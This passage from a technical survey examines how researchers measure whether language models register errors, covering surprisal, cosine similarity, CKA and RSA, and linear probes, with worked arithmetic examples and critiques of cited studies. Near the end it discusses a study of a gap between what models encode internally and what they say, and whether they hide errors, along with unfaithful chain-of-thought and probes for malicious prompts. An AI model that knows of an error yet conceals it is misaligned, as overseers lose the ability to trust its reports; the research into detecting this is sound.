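| Less frequent but normal | cold beer | Smaller in all eight models |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | (the reference) |
| Odd in practice | cold tears | No significant difference in seven models, larger in one |
| Odd in meaning | cold laptops | Larger in all eight models, by 2.3 to 4.7 bits |

Differences in word frequency did not explain these results. Word length had some effect in about half of the models, but the type of change still had an effect. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probabilities are too blunt a measure to reveal a model's syntactic knowledge, though they accept that the models distinguish well-formed from faulty sentences fairly well.

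Hu and colleagues' theory can explain the laptops example. A craving for a glass of cold laptops is a very improbable message, so the sentence should have a high surprisal even though its grammar is correct. The pair also fails their condition for a fair test, because the sentences about water and laptops express different messages. The reversed ending has an advantage because "a glass of water" is a common phrase, so only the word after it is unexpected.

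Hu and colleagues also reply to an earlier argument by Leivada and other researchers that models should be able to judge a sentence without a partner for comparison, because people can. Hu and colleagues argue that a test has to suit the system being tested. Models are trained to predict text, and predicting text well depends on the message as well as the grammar. Leivada and colleagues respond that researchers still cannot infer bad grammar from a surprisal value unless they have already ruled out every other fault.

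Both positions are compatible with the measurements. Leivada and colleagues are right that a rise in surprisal does not identify its cause. But the models may still have the distinction, because string probability may combine several kinds of information that the model keeps separate internally. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary and scrambled sentences, and it ranked grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones better than probability did. The probe was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, and its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with log probability (0.09 to 0.47).

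Li and Kim tested the same point more directly by training probes on grammatical sentences with unusually low probability and ungrammatical ones with unusually high probability. A probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule from these sentences. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. Probes can therefore decode grammaticality from the hidden states separately from probability, but this does not show that the models use this information.

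The dispute also applies to factual and arithmetical errors, but for these researchers want to measure the probability of the message. "17 + 25 = 43" is grammatical, so its message makes it improbable. Researchers still have to exclude reasons other than the error why one message might be less probable than another.

### When the context makes an error less surprising

An error can also have a low surprisal because of the words around it. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied this with short Dutch stories from experiments on human reading. In one story, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. This makes sense only if she ate an apple the first time. The researchers varied both pieces of fruit and measured the surprisal of "apple" in the last sentence. They used 36 sets of four stories and ten models,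 six of them specialised in Dutch.

| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Does "again ate an apple" fit? | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yellow apple | A green apple | Yes | Lowest |
| A yellow apple | A green pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| A yellow pear | A green apple | No | Second highest |
| A yellow pear | A green pear | No | Highest |

All ten models produced this order. In the third row, "again" is just as wrong as in the fourth, but the apple that Megan did not eat makes the word less surprising. Psychologists call this a coherence illusion because a misleading detail makes an incoherent story seem coherent. Similarly, human readers read the incoherent word faster when a matching distractor came before it.

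The lower surprisal may reflect repetition rather than the story's coherence. Models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the text, and "apple" appears in the third row but not in the fourth. The second and third rows are a better comparison, because each mentions one apple and one pear. Surprisal was higher in the incoherent version, even though it mentioned the apple more recently. The models' predictions therefore depended partly on what Megan had eaten.

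But in a parallel set of stories with "too" instead of "again", the Dutch models gave similar surprisals in the second and third conditions, so a researcher who looked only at surprisal could not have told the coherent stories from the incoherent ones.

Takmaz and colleagues also switched off 25 attention heads in a medium-sized Dutch version of GPT-2, choosing those whose attention patterns differed most between the two incoherent conditions. This changed the surprisal of "apple" in the first three conditions but not in the fourth, and they suggest that these heads track what "again" refers to. But "apple" has appeared earlier in every condition except the fourth, so heads that merely copy earlier words could produce the same pattern.

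A probe on the same model's hidden states identified which of the four versions the model had read with 71.88 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the training round that did best on the test stories. The probe mostly confused the coherent versions with the misleading third one, which suggests that the misleading detail affects the hidden states as well as the predictions.

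### Predicting failure from the surprisal of the input

Surprisal may help predict a model's mistakes even when the input contains no error. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) asked seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to recognise figurative language, such as whether "Washington" meant the city or the US government. They then trained classifiers to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong, using only the probabilities of the input tokens.

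The classifiers used surprisal and three related measures. One was entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Another was a version of surprisal with a penalty for widely spread predictions. The third, the contextual influence score, is the change in the log probability of the next token when the model has read the current one:

influence of token *i* = log₂ P(next token | text including *i*) − log₂ P(next token | text without *i*)

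Unlike surprisal, this score depends on what a token does to the model's predictions after the model has read it.

Mi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted failures that were real with the share of real failures that the classifier caught. A score of 0 means it caught none, and 100 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-14B, a classifier using only average log probability scored 0 on four of the five datasets. On those datasets, a small neural network using all four measures scored between 6 and 34, and between 12 and 40 when it also received separate measurements for the figurative phrase.

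Some of the highest scores are weak evidence about surprisal. For Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset, three simple baselines all had an F1 of 98.9. A classifier that predicted failure every time would get that score if the model failed on about 98 percent of the items, and this is probably what happened. A score of 0 may only mean that the classifier never predicted failure for a model that seldom failed. F1 depends on a cut-off, so the ranking could still be somewhat informative, as it was for the model that answered YES to every question.

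Surprisal was not the most useful measure for the larger models either. On the dataset where Qwen2.5-14B scored 33.5, removing surprisal lowered that result by 10.2 points, while removing the influence score lowered it by 28.2. Individual surprisal values can therefore miss information in how tokens affect later predictions.

These results concern failure prediction. A classifier that links unusual phrasing, such as idioms, to wrong answers has learned which inputs are difficult for the model. Idioms are not mistakes, so the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the model detected an error in the input.

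### Other reasons for a difference in surprisal

Several properties of a text other than errors can raise or lower its surprisal. Researchers can control for most of them, but usually only if they plan the comparison in advance.

| Confound | Effect on surprisal | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | A rare correct word can have a higher surprisal than a common wrong one | Match the words for frequency, or subtract the log frequency of each token from its log probability |
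| Length | Every extra token adds surprisal, so longer texts are less probable | Use texts of equal length, or take the average per token |
| Tokenisation | One model may split a word that another keeps whole | Add up all the tokens in the word, and compare values only within one model |
| Competing wordings | "Paris" and "PARIS" share the probability of a single answer | Fix the format, or add up the probabilities of the variants |
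| Plausibility | A true report of an unlikely event has a high surprisal | Keep the rest of the message the same |
| Repetition | A word that has already appeared has a lower surprisal | Match the number of earlier mentions |

The controls can create new problems. Averaging surprisal over tokens removes the advantage of short texts but dilutes a single error, as in the 50-token example. Takmaz and colleagues scored only the first token of a critical word, which is simple but leaves out any surprisal from the word's later tokens.

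Even the two folder sums are not perfectly matched. The number 42 may be more common than 43 in the training data, and a model could prefer it for that reason. A researcher could check this by also testing the pair "17 + 26 = 43" and "17 + 26 = 42", in which 43 is correct. If the model prefers the right answer in both pairs, the frequency of the numbers cannot explain its preference.

### Which claims a surprisal difference supports

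With such controls, higher surprisal for wrong sums than for correct ones supports the claim that the model's predictions distinguish between them. If the pattern holds for many new sums, it is also good evidence that the model has learned something about addition. A difference in surprisal on the words after the error supports the claim that the error changed the model's later predictions. To call this error detection, researchers would also have to show that harmless changes to the text do not have the same effect.

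Neither result shows how the model arrived at its probabilities, because very different computations can produce similar surprisal values. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between the final probabilities that GPT-2 and another small model, Pythia-160M, gave to the endings of unfinished sentences. But when they converted the models' intermediate hidden states into next-token predictions, the predictions differed greatly. Pythia's early layers favoured fragments of code, while GPT-2's favoured common words.

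A text can have low surprisal and still be wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for a wide class of language models. If such a model is correct and highly confident on a sufficiently long input, there is another input on which its prediction is wrong but has a perplexity close to 1, the lowest possible value. The proof does not show how often such inputs occur in practice.

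The limitation is most serious for a model's own errors, because greedy decoding selects the token with the lowest surprisal at each position, even when that token begins a mistake.

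## Similarity of hidden states with and without the error

The surprisal of a wrong token comes from the prediction a model makes before reading it, so researchers need another measure to study how the error affects the model afterwards. One option is to run the model on a clean text and on a copy with the error, then compare the hidden states at the same layer and the matching token. For the folder problem, they could compare the hidden states at "pays" in "17 + 25 = 42 folders. The school pays" and in the same text with 43 instead of 42.

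The similarity depends on which token is compared, and an average over the whole text mixes three different cases. Before the error, the hidden states in the two runs are identical. At the number, they would differ even in a model that could not add, because 42 and 43 are different tokens. After the number, the two texts are the same again, so any difference in the hidden states must have come from the number through attention.

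### Cosine similarity

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states, *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) ÷ (length of *u* × length of *v*)

The length of a state is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The cosine is 1 if the states point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1.

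Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and clean texts produced (100, 1) while texts with an error produced (100, −1). The dot product is 10,000 − 1 = 9,999 and each state has a length of √10,001, so the cosine is 9,999 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.9998, an angle of just over one degree. Yet the second number separates the two kinds of text perfectly, so a probe using only that number would have an AUROC of 1.

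Large numbers can also make two states look very different when they match in the respect that matters. The states (100, 1) and (−100, 1) have a cosine of −0.9998, which makes them nearly opposite. But if the first number depended on punctuation and the second on whether the sum was right, the states would differ only in the number that depends on punctuation.

### When a few dimensions decide the result

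Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, or dimensions, but a few of them can dominate the cosine in the same way. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed this for four early transformer models in *All Bark and No Bite*. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the average cosine between random tokens from Wikipedia. In one layer of the model XLNet, the average was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed more than 99 percent of it.

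They then removed the dominant dimension and recalculated the cosines. In XLNet's last layer, the new values explained less than 3 percent of the variance in the old ones, so largely different pairs of tokens now counted as similar. But when they set the dominant dimensions to zero inside XLNet and GPT-2, the models' predictions hardly changed. These dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

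Newer models also have dimensions with unusually large values. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a few with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, and removing them can make a model worse. A dimension can therefore be important to the model but unrelated to the property researchers want to measure.

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and found that a single large dimension raised the cosine similarity between languages. For each language, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of negated sentences and their positive versions. In Gemma-3-4B, the mean cosine between the four averages was 0.96, but it fell to 0.64 when they set to zero one dimension that was about 2,000 times as large as the median.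 They could also insert or remove "not" in a translation by adding these averages to the hidden states, which worked about equally well with and without the large dimension.

The direction and size of the distortion vary between models, so researchers have to check each one. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, removing the largest dimension raised the mean cosine from 0.54 to 0.64, while in the Qwen and Llama models it made almost no difference.

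A common remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average hidden state from each state before calculating the cosine. In the two-number example, the average is (100, 0), so centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine drops from 0.9998 to −1. The average has to come from many texts, because centring two different states on their own average always gives a cosine of −1.

Centring works for a dimension that is large but nearly constant, but not for one that also varies widely, as in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. For those layers, Timkey and van Schijndel had to standardise the states, which means centring them and then dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. Standardising made the cosines agree better with human ratings of word similarity in almost all layers. But it also gives every dimension equal weight, including those irrelevant to the error.

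Without such a correction, a cosine close to 1 may be uninformative. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an example from Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, pizza and quantum mechanics, produced final states with a mean cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's outputs over all the tokens of each sentence gave a mean cosine of 0.45.

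The token position chosen for the comparison can have a similar effect in a transformer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that when a token's hidden state contains an extremely large value, that state stays almost the same across inputs. Comparing states at that token would give a high cosine similarity with or without an error, and a single state that large could also dominate an average over the text.

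### Comparing sets of texts

Two other measures compare the relations between texts instead of individual hidden states. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers might take 100 solutions, each in a clean and a faulty version. They calculate how similar the hidden states are for every pair of clean solutions, do the same for the faulty ones, and correlate the two lists. RSA is high if most comparisons agree across the lists, for example if a solution about folders is closer to one about pencils than to one about trains in both. As Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Associations to Activations*, RSA can also compare hidden states with other kinds of data, such as the word associations that a model produces.

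Centred kernel alignment (CKA) serves the same purpose. In its simplest form, *X* is a table of the clean hidden states with one row per text, and *Y* is the same table for the faulty versions. Researchers subtract each column's average and calculate:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² ÷ (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the cosine between two tables of text-by-text similarities, each treated as one long list. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) call this measure one of the most widely used for comparing neural networks.

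If all the hidden states rotate together, CKA stays at 1, but the cosine similarity between corresponding states can fall. For this reason, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both measures to compare models trained on clean and on noisy data.

However, this tolerance is a serious weakness for error detection. Suppose every error shifted the hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. This would give a probe a very clear signal. But CKA subtracts the average of each set separately, which removes the shift, so the result is exactly 1. The same applies to RSA if researchers measure similarity by the distance between states, because a common shift leaves all the distances unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) states the general rule that a change has no effect on such a measure if it leaves the pairwise similarities unchanged.

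Prominent but irrelevant features can also distort RSA and CKA. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that computed the same difficult function looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple functions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that parts of the hidden states irrelevant to the task can completely dominate RSA.

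### When a model recovers from damaged text

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck used cosine similarity to study why models sometimes answer correctly when part of the input is damaged. They first trained two small models from scratch, with 4 and 10 layers and no feed-forward blocks, to continue error-free number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. For the test, they replaced 10 to 90 percent of the numbers with zeros, a number from within the sequence's range, or a number from outside it. They never changed the last number, and the correct continuation stayed the same. A case counted as recovered if the model still gave this continuation and as failed otherwise. When zeros replaced 30 percent of the numbers, the 10-layer model was right about two thirds of the time.

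In the 10-layer model, the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden states in the clean and damaged runs stayed near 0.95 across the layers when the model recovered, but fell to about 0.40 by the final layer when it failed.

The amount of damage could explain this difference, because heavy damage changes the hidden states more and also causes more failures. Garg and Beck therefore compared only sequences with the same share of damaged numbers. The cosine still separated recovered from failed cases with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the layer and the type of damage. Part of this result is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer directly from the final hidden state, so two runs that give the same number are likely to have similar final states. The earlier layers are therefore more interesting evidence.

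Garg and Beck then tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and on questions about a short passage. They damaged the text in four ways:

- deleting words
- replacing words with common ones such as "the" and "of"
- scrambling the letters inside words
- inserting irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim."

The cosine was less informative here. On passage questions with missing or replaced words, failed cases had lower cosines than recovered cases in the later layers. With scrambled letters or irrelevant sentences, and on multiple-choice questions in general, the two groups often had similar cosines. A probe that used the damaged run's full hidden state predicted recovery better than the cosine did. The pretrained models' hidden states therefore contained information about the outcome that the cosine did not capture,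 as in the example with (100, 1) and (100, −1).

Garg and Beck suggest that feed-forward blocks and pretraining may explain the contrast with the small models, but they did not test the two separately. They also computed cosine similarity without centring the hidden states, so dimensions with large values may have masked some of the differences.

#### Detecting the damage and predicting the failure

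In the pretrained models, a probe could detect the damage almost perfectly from the earliest layers. In the first layer of the small 10-layer model, the probe's AUROC was 0.98 for zeros but only 0.60 for numbers from within the sequence's range, which are wrong only in relation to their neighbours. The AUROC for these in-range numbers rose to 0.84 by the seventh layer, which suggests that the model gradually computes something about how well the numbers fit the sequence. But Garg and Beck used the same replacement number throughout each sequence, so the probe may have relied partly on repetition.

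Another probe used only the first layer's hidden state at the last token of the damaged prompt to predict whether a pretrained model would fail. Its mean AUROC was 0.78. Flagging the 10 percent of prompts with the highest scores would catch 16 to 33 percent of all failures, depending on the model, compared with 10 percent for random flagging. The model would fail on 58 to 77 percent of the flagged prompts.

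These figures combine prompts with different amounts of damage, so the probe may have partly measured how damaged the prompt was. This probe is also much weaker than the one for damage itself.

#### Where the recovery takes place

Garg and Beck used activation patching to find out where the damage matters. They ran the models on damaged text, overwrote some of the hidden states with those from the clean run, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer changed. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, overwriting a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as overwriting an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, overwriting undamaged positions had more effect, and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from overwriting the last token, where the model predicts the next number.

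The pretrained models showed the same shift, though its depth varied with the task. Garg and Beck could test the shift only for replaced words and scrambled letters, because patching requires both texts to have the same number of tokens.

No single layer's attention heads seem essential for recovery. When Garg and Beck made all eight heads in one layer of the 10-layer model attend equally to every earlier position, accuracy with 30 percent zeros averaged 65 percent, compared with 67 percent before.

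The patching results show when information from the damaged positions has reached other parts of the text, but they do not show a special repair process. Attention moves information towards the last token in any text, so one would expect a similar shift for words without errors. Garg and Beck also measured the size of the change in the logit regardless of direction, so a patch that made the correct answer less likely would count as much as one that made it more likely.

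Another test moved the last token's hidden state step by step from its clean value to its damaged one. Small steps changed the logit almost in proportion to their size, but over the full distance the change was no longer proportional. In the final layer, the departure from proportionality was about six to eight times as large in failed cases as in recovered ones. The distance between two hidden states is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer will change.

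### What high and low similarity can mean

In Garg and Beck's experiments, high similarity usually went with a correct answer, because the damage did not change what the answer should be. In general, high and low similarity each have several possible explanations. The table shows how these apply to the folder problem and lists possible ways for researchers to tell them apart.

| Similarity | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
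|---|---|---|
| High | The model took no notice of the wrong sum | Even a probe cannot separate 42 from 43 at later tokens |
| High | The model repaired the error | Similarity is lower in earlier layers, and the answer is 84 dollars |
| High | The model registered the error in a few small dimensions | A probe separates wrong sums from correct ones |
| Low | The model registered the error | Many different errors shift the states in the same direction, and harmless edits do not |
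| Low | The model is building on the error | The states resemble those after the correct sum "17 + 26 = 43" |
| Low | The texts simply differ | A harmless edit lowers similarity by the same amount |

Some of these can be true at once. A model might register the error and still go on to calculate 86 dollars.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of similarity being a poor guide to performance. Ye, Wong and colleagues replaced one step in a worked solution with a wrong one, removed the steps after it, and used RSA to compare the hidden states with those from the clean solution. For Gemma-2-9B, RSA was 0.42 on a bracket-matching task and 0.25 on a logic task. Yet when the model wrote its own solutions, it got every bracket problem wrong and 99 percent of the logic problems right.

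Other measurements showed two things that nobody could have inferred from the RSA values. On the bracket task, a probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested with 82 percent accuracy, so the model had useful information that did not lead to correct answers. On the logic task, the wrong step increased the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, which suggests that the model did not depend on the written steps.

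Chen, Lin and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from high similarity. They took the 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they stood alone but not when they were part of a task, and compared the hidden states at the tokens of the false claim in the two settings. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 in every layer. They conclude that the model "registers the error" in both settings and merely fails to act on it within the task.

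But both prompts contain the same false claim in the same words, so the hidden states at those tokens should be very similar whether the model detected the error in both prompts or in neither. To show that the model detects the error, researchers would have to compare the false claim with a true version, such as Einstein winning the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric effect. The result also depends on the token position. At the last token of the prompt, the hidden states from the two conditions formed clearly separate groups in the middle layers, though this could be due to the extra instructions in the task prompts.

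Chen, Lin and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.96 between the model's perplexity on the false claims in the two conditions, and they infer that the claims were equally surprising to the model in both. A correlation cannot show this, because it doesn't depend on the overall level of perplexity. If the task had halved every perplexity value, the correlation would have been 1.

### Which comparisons are needed

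A similarity value is informative only when compared with other values from the same model, layer and position. Suppose changing 42 to 43 lowers the average cosine at "pays" from 1 to 0.97. If changing "blue folders" to "green folders" also lowers it to 0.97, the drop is no evidence of error detection. The harmless edit used for comparison should change the same number of tokens as the error, at a similar distance from the point of measurement.

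Even a larger drop in similarity for the wrong sum would not show that the model detected the error. The price depends on the number of folders but not on their colour, so a model could process 42 and 43 differently without checking the sum. The correct sum "17 + 26 = 43" is therefore a stricter control. If the wrong sum changes the later hidden states in a way that the correct sum does not, and the same is true of many other sums, the difference is more likely to reflect the error itself.

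Paraphrases are a further control because they change the wording but keep the meaning. Ye and colleagues paraphrased their reasoning steps for this purpose. They also accepted a wrong step only if it changed the length by at most two tokens and did not raise the perplexity too much. These limits make it less likely that a difference comes from length or odd wording.

The compared tokens also have to correspond. If an error adds or removes a token, every later token shifts by one position, so comparing the texts position by position would pair different words. Garg and Beck avoided this by comparing the last token of each prompt, which was the same in both versions.

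These measures need a clean copy of the text, so they are largely limited to injected errors. To use them on a model's own error, researchers would first have to find and correct the mistake, which would make a detector unnecessary. A system that receives a damaged prompt from a user also lacks a clean copy, so Garg and Beck's failure probe uses only the damaged prompt.

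## Probes trained to find an error placed in the input

Unlike similarity measures, a probe requires clean copies only for training. Researchers can then use it to score a text without comparing it to a clean copy.

### Training and testing a linear probe

Suppose researchers want a probe that flags wrong sums. They write several hundred solutions, each in a correct and a faulty version, and label the correct ones 0 and the faulty ones 1. They run the model on every text and save the hidden state at a fixed place, such as the last token after layer 15. Each hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers. The researchers then train the probe to predict the label from these numbers, without changing the model.

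The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here the *x*s are the numbers in the hidden state, usually after standardising, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and *b* to lower the average surprisal of the correct labels. In the two-number example from the previous section, clean texts gave (100, 1) and faulty texts (100, −1). With weights of 0 and −4 and *b* = 0, a probe gives the faulty texts a *z* of 4 (a score of 0.98) and the clean texts a *z* of −4 (a score of 0.02).

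A probe with thousands of weights and only hundreds of training texts can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so its score on the training texts means little. Researchers therefore test it on texts not used in training. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the texts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. They usually do this for every layer and report the best layer's score.

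The clean and faulty versions of a problem have to be kept together, either in the training set or in the test set, so that the probe isn't tested on near-copies of its training texts. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on questions in two versions, one with a document that contradicted the known answer and one without the conflict. When a random split separated the versions, accuracy in one layer was 24 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the nearest training text usually had the opposite label. When the versions were kept together, accuracy was 56 percent. If near-copies share a label, separating them inflates the probe's measured accuracy.

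### Why finding the error in the hidden states is not enough

If a probe passes such a test, the hidden states contain information about the error. But the text also contains this information, since checking the addition reveals the error, and the hidden states preserve the text almost completely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under mild assumptions two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token, even in an untrained model with random weights. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six trained models, and they could reconstruct the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer.

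A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about an error, in the usual mathematical sense, than the text does. The hidden states of a model that cannot add still encode "17 + 25 = 43", and a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the equation and check it.

What the model can change is how easily a limited reader gets at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the original, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. They define usable information for a particular set of permitted prediction rules, such as all linear probes:

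usable information = average surprisal of the label without the input − average surprisal of the label with the input

Both averages are calculated using the best rule in the permitted set. If half of the texts contain an error, predicting the labels without seeing the texts gives a surprisal of 1 bit per label. If the best linear probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, the surprisal is 0.15 bits, so the hidden states contain 0.85 bits of usable information about the label. A model's computation can increase usable information, just as decrypting a message does.

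Four sums show how this might work for arithmetic:

| | = 42 | = 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | correct | wrong |
| 17 + 26 | wrong | correct |

A linear classifier that reads only the words gives each number a weight and adds up the weights. The two correct sums together contain the same numbers as the two wrong ones, so their combined scores are equal, and no set of weights can score both wrong sums above both correct ones. But if the model has compared each result with the true sum and stored the outcome in one dimension of its activations, a linear probe can easily separate the correct sums from the wrong ones. A linear probe's success would therefore suggest that the model had made this comparison.

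This argument depends on the choice of errors. If every wrong result were too large, with no errors like "17 + 26 = 42", a linear probe could separate correct sums from wrong ones by subtracting the two added numbers from the stated result. The probe would then be doing the arithmetic itself.

### Controls for the probe and the wording

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using hidden states from an early language model, ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. A linear probe was right 97.2 percent of the time on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The difference between the two scores,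 which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the hidden states.

The random labels have to preserve any shortcut the researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to success after activation patching. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B.

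Neither control rules out that the wording reveals the label. Researchers can test for this by training a classifier on the text alone and using its score as a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) does this for several well-known probing studies. One of them trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On its statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier using only short sequences of words and characters reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so probes of the hidden states could hardly do better. But when Garg trained the text classifier on these statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49. The published probes scored 0.97, so the wording of the number comparisons cannot explain their success on translations.

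In other studies too, the advantage of probes over text classifiers depends on the task. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers that use simple word counts usually detect malicious prompts with an accuracy above 95 percent, close to that of probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether probes can identify the capabilities a request calls for when its wording is deliberately misleading. The probes were right 79 percent of the time and the text classifiers about 62 percent.

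An injected error is a property of the prompt, and such properties can be very easy to detect from the wording alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one probe predicts with 98 percent accuracy whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends, but text features such as the year reach 94 to 95 percent. The paper treats this probe only as a check that the experimental materials work.

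Subtracting the baseline score from the probe's score can understate what the hidden states add, because they may have lost some of the easy information in the words while gaining new information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains two classifiers on the text features and gives the hidden state to only one. The difference in their performance shows what the hidden state contributes beyond those features.

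When two properties always occur together in the data, no control can show which one a probe detects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, and it was right every time. Each type came from a different question set, so the probe could have been recognising the question set. After they removed the linear traces of the question set and the format from the hidden states, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that format explains the whole result. But because each question set matched one type of reasoning, removing the traces of one also removed those of the other, and the experiment cannot show which the probe had used.

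Researchers can also replace the trained model or the trained probe with a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains probes on copies of a model with random weights, which separates structure that the trained model computed from structure already in the input. Yen scored texts along random directions in the hidden states. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a contrast of 170 statements, but 95 percent of random directions in the same layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91. On small, uniform sets of texts, a random direction can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.9.

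### The experiment with corrupted arithmetic

"The Knowing-Saying Gap" by Goel and colleagues is the fullest test of whether a probe can find an injected arithmetic error. A program generated 500 problems from 12 templates, covering percentages, rates, geometry and similar topics. The problems were made into 1,400 conversations, 500 clean and 900 corrupted. In the corrupted ones, the steps after the wrong answer used the wrong value.

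Goel and colleagues used five types of error. For the test on unseen types, they trained the probe on four types and tested it on the fifth. The last column shows the lowest result among the five model variants.

| Error type | What the program did | Lowest AUROC when the type was absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | Added 1 to the correct value | 0.92 |
| Wrong operator | For example, added instead of multiplying | 0.93 |
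| Wrong percentage base | Used 100 − *p* instead of *p* | 0.99 |
| Wrong unit | For example, gave hours instead of minutes | 1.00 |
| Wrong magnitude | Multiplied the correct value by 10 | 1.00 |

They also kept all versions of a problem in the same fold, which changed the best AUROC by at most 0.003, so memorised problems do not explain the result. But 500 problems from 12 templates share a lot of wording, and this split still allowed the same template to appear in both training and testing. Holding out whole templates would have been a stricter test.

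The main results compare the probe with six measures of uncertainty in the model's output, such as the average log probability of the generated tokens and the gap between the two most probable tokens.

| Model | Probe, detecting the error | Probe, predicting failure | Best uncertainty measure, detecting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
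| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The comparison between the probe and the uncertainty measures is uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and each uncertainty measure is a single number that involves no training. One of these measures, the highest entropy at any generated token, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in the standard models shown. A measure that gives every text the same score also has an AUROC of 0.500, so this one may not have varied between texts.

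The four standard models' lack of hedging is weak evidence that they were hiding something, because their replies may have been too short to include a caveat. The standard Qwen3-4B's replies to corrupted problems averaged 18 tokens. When Goel and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence, most ratings were extreme, and answers with very high ratings were wrong about as often as answers with very low ones.

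### What the first layers show

At layer 0, where the hidden states are just the token embeddings, the probe's AUROC at the last token was exactly 0.5 in every model. At layer 1, it was 0.38 to 0.41 higher. Goel and colleagues infer that the signal "arises from computation rather than token identity".

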